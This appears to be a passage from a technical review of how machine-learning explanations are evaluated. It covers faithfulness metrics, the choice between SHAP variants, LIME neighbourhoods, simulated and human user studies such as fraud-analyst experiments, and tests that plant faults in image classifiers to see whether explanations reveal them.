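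Infidelity depends just as much on which changes one tries. Each mark is coded as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is gone. Attributions of 0.1 for the missed payment and 0.3 each for the income and the debt predict exactly how much the score falls when one mark is removed, so their infidelity over single removals is zero. But if the income and the debt are both removed, the attributions predict a fall of 0.6, and the score falls by only 0.4.

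Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four inputs and three explanations, each of which scores best on a different metric. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

They describe metrics of this sort by means of three choices, which together make up a faithfulness specification. For an explanation *e* of the model's output on *x*,

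Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜[ℓ(*ω*; *s*)], with each *ω* drawn from *ν*.

The comparisons, *ν*, specify which altered inputs to compare with the original and how often to use each. The assessment, ℓ, measures how well the explanation did, based on the model's scores on the original and on one altered input. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines all the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the marked features are removed. This is a single comparison, so there is nothing to aggregate. Infidelity is calculated from many random comparisons, by averaging the squared gap between the predicted and actual fall in each and adding a minus sign so that higher is better.

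Shanklin and colleagues also require the tester to set the comparisons without looking at how the model responds to them. They do this to keep the three choices separate, but the requirement also makes it harder for a company to pick comparisons that favor its explanations.

They rewrote eight published metrics in this form and sorted them into three families. Correspondence tests treat attribution scores as predictions of how the output will change. Infidelity is a strict test of this kind, while faithfulness correlation only requires predicted and actual changes to rise and fall together. Doubling the attributions above to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 would leave the correlation over single removals perfect but raise the infidelity from zero to about 0.06. The correlation is enough for finding out which mark matters most, but not by how much it matters more than the others.

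Dependence tests disturb the features that an explanation names and rate the explanation higher when the output changes more. Comprehensiveness is one such test. Another removes features one at a time, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the model's score falls. These tests suit a reader who plans to change the named features.

Tests of retained support keep only the features the explanation names, or disturb all the others, and check whether the model's score drops. Sufficiency is the simplest of these tests. Tests of this kind would suit a doctor who wants to know whether the shadow highlighted on an X-ray would be enough for the model's diagnosis if the rest of the image looked normal.

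All eight metrics aggregate by taking either a mean or a correlation. The scheme would also allow taking the worst result, which might suit an auditor worried about small groups such as recent immigrants.

### Why the use has to decide

Shanklin and colleagues think that faithfulness metrics mostly disagree because they check different things, rather than because some are inaccurate or because they rest on rival ideas of faithfulness. They are like two people checking a warehouse inventory who agree that it should be accurate. One checks that everything on the list is in the building, and the other checks that everything in the building is on the list.

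According to Shanklin and colleagues, asking what the inventory is for will settle a dispute like that, which more precise measurement won't do. They list three sources of reasons for choosing a specification: the form of the explanation, any rules about what it must disclose, and the purposes the disclosure serves.

Jacovi and Goldberg made a related proposal in 2021, that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people read into it. This seems a useful safeguard, because a bank that gives "missed payment" as the reason for a refusal should not be able to defend that reason afterwards by choosing whichever of the three meanings turned out to be true.

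The use of an explanation may not settle every choice about what it must be faithful to, though. Shanklin and colleagues applied their scheme to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. They found good reasons to compare the applicant with someone who barely qualified, but competing reasons about how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In such a case, it seems better to report the results under both specifications than to present one as the definitive measure.

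Their diagnosis also depends partly on how they set up the problem. The assessment may consult only the model's outputs, which excludes the view that a faithful explanation must get the internal computation right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness layer by layer, so they differ on what an explanation must be accurate about, and this disagreement looks more like the politicians' dispute than the warehouse one. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that such rival conceptions are possible, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and selected features that explain single predictions. It does not cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, or tests that retrain the model without certain features.

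### True to the model or true to the data

Most of these tests involve removing a feature, but a model that expects an income cannot run without one. Someone has to decide what to put in its place. This decision matters a great deal for SHAP, which computes Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the features. They become known one at a time, and each gets the average change in the model's expected output at the moment it becomes known, over every possible order. With *M* features,

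*φ*ᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all the orders, *S* is the set of features already known when feature *i* arrives, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only *S* is known.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two definitions of *v*(*S*). The interventional version, which some researchers call marginal, fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population. The conditional version uses values typical of people who share the known features.

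Suppose a model calculates an applicant's risk score as 10 times their debt, measured in standard deviations above the average. The application also lists the number of credit cards, which the model doesn't use but which has a correlation of 0.8 with debt. One applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so his score is 10, compared with an average of 0.

In the interventional version, debt gets all 10 points and the cards get none, because learning about the cards never changes the model's expected output. In the conditional version, the order matters. If we learn his debt first, the expected score goes from 0 to 10 and the cards add nothing. If we learn about the cards first, we expect his debt to be 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the expected score rises to 8 and the debt adds the remaining 2. Averaging the two orders gives debt (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points and the cards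 (0 + 8)/2 = 4.

The 4 points are wrong as a description of the model's formula but reasonable as a description of what the cards indicate about the applicant's likely score. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data, and argue that the choice between them should depend on the application.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that predicted deaths within five years from the health records of 25,535 people. They trained it without body mass index, which got no credit from interventional attribution but some from conditional attribution. An auditor might want unused features to get credit. In Rudin's example of a rearrest model that does not use race, conditional attribution could give race a score because it correlates with the inputs. The auditor would be wrong to report that the model uses race, but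 right to investigate whether criminal history is acting as a proxy for it. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

Their argument rests mainly on two experiments. In the first, they trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub and imagined that each applicant could set his most important features, up to ten, to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they used the interventional values to choose the features.

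This experiment is a weaker test than it appears. For a linear model, the interventional value of feature *i* is *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ), where *β*ᵢ is its weight, *x*ᵢ the applicant's value and *μ*ᵢ the average. That is exactly how far the model's output moves when the feature is set to its average, so a ranking by this number was bound to perform best. The experiment clearly shows what the interventional version measures, but real applicants cannot set their age to the average, and paying off a debt usually changes other entries as well.

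In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by the conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the interventional values.

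However, the interventional values did about as well once the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who cares more about the data than the model may therefore be better off changing the model than the explanation.

Neither version shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version that does, but using it requires knowing what causes what. In the credit card example, the cards would get 4 points if opening cards leads people into debt, and none if something else, such as a habit of overspending, causes both.

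The field has not settled on a default version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) calls the interventional version dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) calls the conditional one standard. Anyone who receives "SHAP values" without being told which version was used cannot tell whether a score of 4 means that the model used the feature.

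Choosing the right version doesn't guarantee better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made the reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, although explanations made them more confident. The usual metrics, including one for faithfulness, poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations. Guo and colleagues' proof about ideal reasoners makes the lack of improvement less surprising, since the reviewers had to judge the transaction, whereas the versions differ in the information they give about the model.

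### How wide a range of inputs the explanation must cover

An explanation can also be right for small changes to the input and wrong for large ones. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant who owes £10,000 or more a risk score of 0.8, and the score falls steadily to 0.3 as the debt falls from £10,000 to nothing. If an applicant who owes £20,000 pays off £1,000, his score will not change, so an explanation that covers only small changes gives debt no importance. If he pays off everything, his score will fall by 0.5, so an explanation that compares him with someone who owes nothing gives debt a lot of importance.

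Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME and a common way of computing SHAP, all do a version of the same thing. Each fits a simple model *g* to the complicated model *f* around a case *x*₀:

*g*\* = argmin over *g* of E[ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, *ξ*)], with *ξ* drawn from *Z*.

In words, the method picks the simple model with the smallest average error over random alterations *ξ* of the case. The neighbourhood *Z* is the set of alterations to try and how often to try each, and here ℓ measures the gap between the two models. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the gap. The applicant's debt would appear not to matter under Vanilla Gradients, which uses tiny changes, but would appear to matter under Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero.

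Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best simple model available. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least *d*, because every simple model is wrong by at least *d* somewhere and one can draw a neighbourhood that includes that input. So unless *g* can copy the complicated model exactly, asking for the best explanation is pointless until someone has specified the neighbourhood. The theorem does not show that explanations fail on cases anyone cares about, since the input where the error occurs may be absurd or have nothing to do with the applicant.

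The same choice can decide which method scores best on a benchmark. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions from a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, this should barely change the prediction. When they set these features to zero, the best methods were those that also set features to zero or scale them towards it, such as LIME and Occlusion. When they added random noise instead, the best methods were Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rely on small changes to the features.

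One suggested rule for narrowing the choice is that if the model being explained is linear, the explanation should return its weights. For continuous data, Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME pass this test. LIME and SHAP fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input, but this may not be a defect for every use. Suppose a model adds 2 points to an applicant's risk score for each missed payment, and an applicant has missed none. If he is planning his next year, he needs the weight, 2, because it is how much a missed payment would add to his score. If he wants to know why he was refused, he needs the product, 0, which shows that missed payments added nothing.

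Whoever supplies an explanation should also say how widely it applies. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of one prediction reveals nothing definite about a complicated model unless the model's developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. The £20,000 example depends on such an assertion. If the model could have any shape, the fact that debt has no importance at exactly £20,000 would not rule out a sudden jump in its output at £19,900.

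Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore want researchers to report the assumptions behind every attribution, and offer a ten-item checklist. The choices they list include the meaning of a feature's absence, the reference to compare with, and the neighbourhood. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think that which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. That is too pessimistic when the reader has a definite question. The applicant who owes £20,000 and can spare £1,000 can choose between the two explanations without any such preference, because only one of them is about his options.

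### One record for several readers

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defined interpretability relative to a person's role in the system, which encouraged the idea that people who need different things explained should each get their own explanation. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper on the programme of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, proposes an alternative. It starts from a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same attribution chart and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness concerns how the chart relates to the model, but each of them also wants to know whether the chart answers their question.

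The paper recommends a single record per decision that gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions. The record also shows where the answers diverge and does not merge them into one verdict. The paper calls this property hospitality.

For the applicant with three marks against him, such a record might show that removing only the missed payment would lower his score by 0.10, while removing only the low income would lower it by 0.30. It might also show that an otherwise ordinary application scores 0.50 with a missed payment and 0.20 with a low income. It could then include a warning that the missed payment looks less important than the low income in the first comparison and more important in the second.

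A shared record has an advantage over separate explanations when the bank has something to hide. A bank that writes one account for applicants and another for its regulator can make each look good, and nobody outside the bank will see both. A shared record also makes it less likely that a lawyer will treat advice about getting the loan as the reason for the refusal, because it keeps each answer with the question it addresses.

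However, a longer record gives a loan officer more chances to read the wrong line, and only an experiment could show whether people would mix up the answers. Someone must also still specify a claim, comparisons and a tolerance for each answer in the record. The table below gives a starting point for the main uses.

| Use | What the explanation must match | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
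| Finding a fault | The model's behaviour, or the internal step behind it, on the cases that go wrong | Change the named input or component and see whether the errors stop |
| Telling an applicant why the bank refused him | The model's score for his application, relative to one that would barely pass | Replace the named factors with the values of a borderline applicant |
| Telling him how to get the loan | The model's response to changes he can make | Run the altered application, including any other entries that would change with it |
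| Auditing for bias | The model's outputs across groups, including effects that work through correlated inputs | Compare outputs on many cases chosen by the auditor |
| Scientific discovery | The phenomenon that the model may have captured | Collect new data or run an experiment |
| Safety work that treats explanations as leads | Enough of the model's behaviour or internal activity to show where to look | Check each lead by other means |
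| Safety work that must rule out a dangerous mechanism | The internal computation, including on inputs nobody has tried | Disable the named mechanism and search for others that could do the same job |

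## Testing explanations on the task they are meant for

The comparisons in that table test whether an explanation is right, but not whether it helps anyone do a job better. The direct way to find out is to have people do the job with and without the explanation. These experiments are slow and expensive, so each usually covers only a few explanation methods, and researchers tend to pick the popular ones. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a cheaper first step called simulated evaluation, in which researchers train a program to do the task, see which explanations help it, and try only those on people.

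### How a program stands in for the user

The researcher first writes the question the user has to answer and a rule that gives the correct answer. The question might be whether raising one feature will raise the model's output. She then generates many cases, each containing exactly what a person would see: the input, perhaps the model's prediction, and an explanation.

She trains a program, typically a small neural network, on some of these cases with the correct answers attached, much as a participant in an experiment gets practice questions with feedback. Then she measures its accuracy on new cases. She repeats this with a new program for each explanation method, and once with no explanation. If one method gives clearly higher accuracy than the rest, she tests it in the experiment with people.

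Earlier simulations mostly followed a fixed rule, such as always changing the feature with the largest score. Here the program learns from examples how to use the explanation, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance how a person would use it.

Questions about a whole model take more work. "Did this model learn from faulty data?" has the same answer for every prediction the model makes, so a program given explained predictions from only one model could memorise the answer. The researcher has to train many models, about half of them on faulty data, and give the program a batch of explained predictions from each.

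### Two tasks with opposite winners

Chen and colleagues ran the whole procedure, including the experiment with people, on two tasks. For each task they recruited 80 crowd workers and assigned 20 to each of four conditions. Every worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

In one task, the workers saw the height and length of a piece of furniture and the price a model gave it, and had to say whether making it longer would raise that price. In the other, the models predicted people's incomes from American census data. Before training some of these models, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, which is a common way to fill in missing values. The workers looked at charts of 1,000 explained predictions and had to say whether the model was faulty.

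| Task | Who answered | With LIME | With SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | Program | 99.7% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| Effect of raising a feature | People | 69.4% | 41.4% | 48.6% |
| Detecting the missing-values fault | Program | 75.9% | 100% | 67.3% |
| Detecting the missing-values fault | People | 48.0% | 67.4% | 40.7% |

Both the program and people did better with LIME on the furniture and with SHAP on the fault. For people, the differences between the methods were statistically significant, though only barely for the fault (*p* = 0.041).

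A simplified version of the furniture task shows why SHAP failed there. Suppose a table's price is highest at a length of 12.5 and falls by the square of the distance from it, so tables of length 11.5 and 13.5 each lose $1. If the lengths in the data are spread evenly from 7.5 to 17.5, the average table loses about $8.33. SHAP compares each table with the average, so it gives both tables' lengths a score of about +7.33. These scores are correct, but they don't show that lengthening the first table raises its price while lengthening the second lowers it. LIME fits a straight line to prices near the table in question, which slopes up at 11.5 and down at 13.5.

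SHAP's fine detail probably helped reveal the fault. A model trained on the altered data may learn that people aged exactly 38 are unusually rich, which would put a spike at 38 in a chart of SHAP scores against age. A straight line fitted over a range of ages could easily miss the spike.

The SHAP scores were useless for predicting a price change but were the best tool for finding a fault. Anyone who chose between LIME and SHAP by a single faithfulness score would therefore have used the wrong one for one of the two tasks.

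The third task was to predict a model's output. Chen and colleagues compared their program's results with those of an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. LIME again did best, raising people's accuracy from 70.7% to 81.9% and the program's from 88.7% to 100%. However, the LIME display in that experiment included the simple model's own prediction, which nearly gives the answer away. When the program received only the simple model's weights, its accuracy was 96.3%. That is still an improvement, but the drop from 100% shows how easily an explanation can score well because of something in the display that doesn't explain the model.

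### What the program leaves out

The program learned to use LIME on the furniture almost perfectly, reaching 92.9% accuracy with only four practice cases. The workers averaged 69.4%, but their accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, because many of them worked out how to use the scores and others never did. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against using the program's accuracy to predict people's accuracy, and against relying on small differences between methods.

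Their pilot studies revealed problems that a simulation can miss. Workers struggled when the furniture had three or more features, so the final version had two. Early instructions explained that a positive importance score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many workers thought this meant that raising the measurement would raise the price, and they relied on that instead of learning from the feedback. A simulation would not have revealed this misunderstanding, because a program doesn't read the instructions. The final instructions gave less detail.

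Simulated evaluation doesn't test faithfulness either. If misleading explanations happened to correlate with the right answers, the program would learn to use that correlation and score well. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to test separately whether candidate explanations are faithful and stable.

Testing explanations on a program instead of a person may underrate some of them. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be valuable both for the information it carries and for leading people to make better use of what they already know. For example, a loan officer might see a note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants. The note gives almost no information about whether a particular applicant will repay, so a program might gain little from it, but it could prompt the officer to read a self-employed applicant's accounts more carefully.

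These results make simulated evaluation a promising way to rule out bad candidates, but the evidence is early. The furniture had two features, its prices came from an invented formula, and the fault was quite obvious. When Chen and colleagues altered only 5% of the relevant records, the program's accuracy fell to about 81% with SHAP and 61% with LIME.

### Random highlights that improved accuracy

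Even a real improvement in people's performance can be misleading. Guo and colleagues used their decision framework to re-analyse two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones with the help of a model. Some saw a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the model, some saw similar reviews, and some saw a heatmap that highlighted words at random.

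The genuine heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), the similar reviews by 0.08, and the random heatmap by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Only about 0.03 of the genuine heatmap's gain can therefore be credited to its choice of highlighted words, and even that is uncertain because the two heatmaps' intervals overlap. Without the random heatmap for comparison, readers would probably have credited the whole 0.10 to what the genuine one revealed about the model.

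The genuine heatmap does not seem to have been a weak point of comparison. Guo and colleagues call it a LIME heatmap in their main text, but their appendix describes rebuilding it from the ten words with the largest weights in a linear model. If so, it was highly faithful, because the model computes with those weights.

Random highlights contain no information about the review, so how could they help? One possibility is that they made the model look more thorough and people followed it more often. Suppose the model is right with probability *a*, and highlights of any kind make people adopt its answer more often by an amount *d*, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy then rises by *ad* from the cases where the model is right and falls by (1 − *a*)*d* from the cases where it is wrong, which leaves a net gain of

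*d*(2*a* − 1).

With illustrative values of *a* = 0.85 and *d* = 0.10, the gain is 0.07. This would fit the rest of the re-analysis, in which people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the improvement an ideal reasoner could achieve. People who are poor at a task can gain a lot by following a decent model.

With a model that was right only 40% of the time, the same highlights would lower accuracy. An experimenter can look for this effect by measuring how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. An informative explanation should widen the gap between the two rates, while one that merely persuades people will raise both.

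In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical case, random highlights helped because the sensible-looking ones accompanied correct answers. The hotel experiment suggests that highlights may help even without that connection. A gain on the task therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people whether reviews of books and beer were favourable. Guo and colleagues found that four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. They think this was predictable, because the explanations gave people almost no information about the reviews beyond what their own judgements already contained.

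### Fraud analysts and the effect of study design

Two studies tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who, unlike crowd workers judging hotel reviews, have plenty of experience to draw on. The analysts review orders for a large online retailer. A model scores each order for risk, the software approves the safest and rejects the riskiest, and the analysts decide most of those in between.

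In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed the analysts orders in three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from decision trees.

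The score made the analysts about a quarter faster but lowered their accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0%. With explanations, their accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more like their real job. They lowered the share of fraudulent orders from half to 15%, the actual rate among the orders that analysts review, and let the analysts pass suspicious orders to a senior colleague, as they normally do. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

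| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
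| Details, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

(The times include a penalty of ten minutes for every order passed to a senior analyst.)

This time the score significantly improved accuracy. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower than the score alone. The fake explanations did about as well as the genuine ones. The analysts reported less confidence with the fakes and rated the information as worse, so they could tell something was wrong, but their decisions were no less accurate.

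Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of Jesus and colleagues, who they say found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues reported that this gain was not significant. The two studies' findings on explanations are therefore closer than they look, since neither showed that adding an explanation to the score improved accuracy. The effect of the score itself changed direction between the studies.

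The lower share of fraud may be part of the reason. An analyst who expects most orders to be legitimate will approve too many when half are fraudulent, and in the first study the analysts caught at most 36% of the fraud. But several things changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Both studies also showed the stages in a fixed order, so the effect of each display can't be separated from the effect of practice. In the second study, SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the fakes were the last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then.

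The measure of success matters as much as the sample. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every order without looking would be right about 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any row of the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured results in money. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking an honest $100 order costs $80, of which $50 is the expected loss from customers who give up on the purchase and $30 is the expected loss of their future business.

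By these figures, an analyst who wants to minimise lost revenue should block an order if its probability of fraud, *p*, is above 21%, the point at which 300*p* exceeds 80(1 − *p*). To maximise accuracy, she should block it only if *p* is above 50%. An order with a 30% chance of fraud should therefore be blocked to protect revenue but approved to maximise accuracy. In the table, LIME has the highest accuracy but the largest loss of revenue, because analysts using it blocked fewer legitimate orders but missed more fraud. Those differences could be chance, but they show how a study that measures accuracy could recommend an explanation method that costs its users money.

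A condition with the score and no explanation was also important. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study of five anaesthetists for lacking one. The anaesthetists were better at spotting patients at risk of low blood oxygen with an AI system that gave SHAP explanations than without it, but the system's predictions alone could account for the improvement.

The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later also found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy in their own fraud reviews. A company that chose explanations by asking users whether they liked them would probably have kept LIME.

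The second study still covers only three people, one retailer, explanations that list features, and orders the model was unsure about. The analysts also had little feedback to help them learn how to use the explanations. In interviews, they suggested showing how accurate an explanation had been on earlier orders. This is close to the reliability *r* that someone needs to know before deciding whether to act on a claim.

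Their results are consistent with a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite. It covered 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them involving explanations, and found that providing an explanation did not significantly improve decisions. An average over so many tasks can hide some where explanations help, and it is weak evidence about users such as the bank's engineer, whose question is about the model itself.

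### Whether a simulation would have predicted the result

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the fraud studies to test simulated evaluation on a real job. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, they trained programs on 1,000 orders with the information that the analysts had seen, and tested them on another 500. The programs lost 7.1% of the achievable revenue with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the score alone. The confidence intervals overlapped, so no explanation clearly helped in the simulation, as in the experiment.

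This result is weaker support than it seems, because a program that could learn nothing from explanations would also have found no difference between them. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small. Explanations had little to add in the fraud task, which used a single model and a question about the order. Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from explanations in that situation. In the furniture task, each case came from a different model, so an explanation could reveal something about the model that the height, length and price did not. A more convincing test would use a job in which professionals do much better with one explanation than with another.

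Martin and colleagues also checked whether the programs could predict which orders the analysts would reject. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the programs reached 0.68 to 0.73. The fraud model's own score did about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73, so the simulation added nothing to what the retailer could already predict about individual decisions.

It did suggest a new design to try. When the programs saw the score and the explanation but not the details of the order, their losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading six well-chosen features instead of all 112. This is a hypothesis until analysts try it, and the three analysts Martin and colleagues interviewed tended to regard all the features as similarly important when an order was honest.

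A language model can also stand in for the user, and unlike a small network it can read instructions. Guo and colleagues gave one, Qwen3-14B, descriptions of one to five features from a sparse autoencoder and had it judge whether another model's training data had contained toxic comments. One or two features didn't improve its accuracy, three improved it by 0.02 and five by 0.04. An ideal reasoner would have got nearly all the available information from three features, so Qwen left much of it unused.

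Guo and colleagues suggest that training might help users extract more. But Qwen also wrote the feature descriptions, and no people took part, so the result is weak evidence about whether a human auditor would understand them. Testing whether Qwen is a good substitute for people would require giving people the same descriptions and checking whether the ones that help Qwen also help them.

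## Explanations used to find and fix faults in a model

An engineer debugging a model has more to gain from an explanation than the fraud analysts did, because her question is about the model itself. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine such an engineer in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. She receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The correlation is spurious because the tag is correlated with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it.

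Someone debugging a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the cause and repair it. Each step needs something different from an explanation, and mistakes have different consequences.

| Step | What she needs | Cost of a false lead | Cost of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A sign that something is wrong, even if it misdescribes the cause | Time spent investigating a sound model | The hospital uses the model, and patients get wrong diagnoses |
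| Locating | The input, training data or component responsible | Time spent checking the wrong suspect | A longer search, or a repair that treats only a symptom |
| Repairing | A change that removes the fault and leaves the rest of the model working | A useless repair, or damage to a part that worked | The model goes back into use and everyone believes it is fixed |

During the first two steps, a false lead only wastes time, as long as the engineer checks it. Because her check was quick and reliable, the bank's engineer could use leads that were right just over 5% of the time. Failing to notice a fault is much worse, because then nobody looks for its cause.

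### Planted faults in image classifiers

The classic way to test explanations as debugging tools is to plant a fault and see whether the explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 feature attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four kinds of planted fault. For an image, an attribution is a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the model's output.

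They first created a spurious correlation by pasting every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them. The heat maps revealed the fault. On a scale where 1 means that two images look identical, they scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map of the background's influence. (Against a simpler reference that gave all the importance to the background, two of the 15 methods scored below 0.1.)

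The second fault was wrong labels on 10% of the training images. The heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the model had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The maps may still have been faithful, because a model may use the same pixels of a dog's head whether it has learned to label the animal a dog or a bird, and a map of the pixels can't show which label it learned.

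For the third fault, the researchers reset a network's trained weights to their starting values, one layer at a time from the top. The maps from several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, barely changed. A method that gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a partly reset one is unlikely to help anyone debug either network.

The last fault was the wrong kind of input, such as pictures of clothing given to a model trained on handwritten digits. Many of the maps resembled those from a model trained on clothing. For the simplest gradient method, the visual similarity was 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was close to zero. A program that compared the rankings might therefore detect a difference that a person looking at the maps would miss.

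The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. The testers rejected the last model most firmly, although its maps were uninformative, because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most testers noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted unexpected places, yet some still recommended it.

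### When the engineer has no suspicion

In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to one class of images in each of three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same signal to images it had put in other classes made it move more than 85% of them to the affected class, and as sound only if it moved fewer than 10%.

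The four attribution methods worked fairly well on hand X-rays that contained the tag. The similarity between the faulty model's maps and a map that highlighted only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. But it was 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound model, so an engineer could easily have mistaken a sound model for a faulty one.

The engineer would do worse with images that had no tag. For these images, the similarity between the faulty model's maps and the sound model's was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The paper's rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But an engineer has no sound model to compare with, and a heat map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. If one image in 100 has the tag and she looks at 50 maps chosen at random, there is a 60% chance that she never sees a tag.

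The other two kinds of explanation also required the user to already suspect a particular signal. TCAV measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept, but the user has to supply the concept. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and the user has to choose a test image that contains the signal. The blur was hard to detect with the attribution methods and TCAV, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

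Another 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers. Those who were not warned about spurious signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one, so the explanations made them more doubtful but not enough to reject it. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Similarly, the workers who used SHAP to detect the missing-values fault had already practised on it.

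### What later work changes

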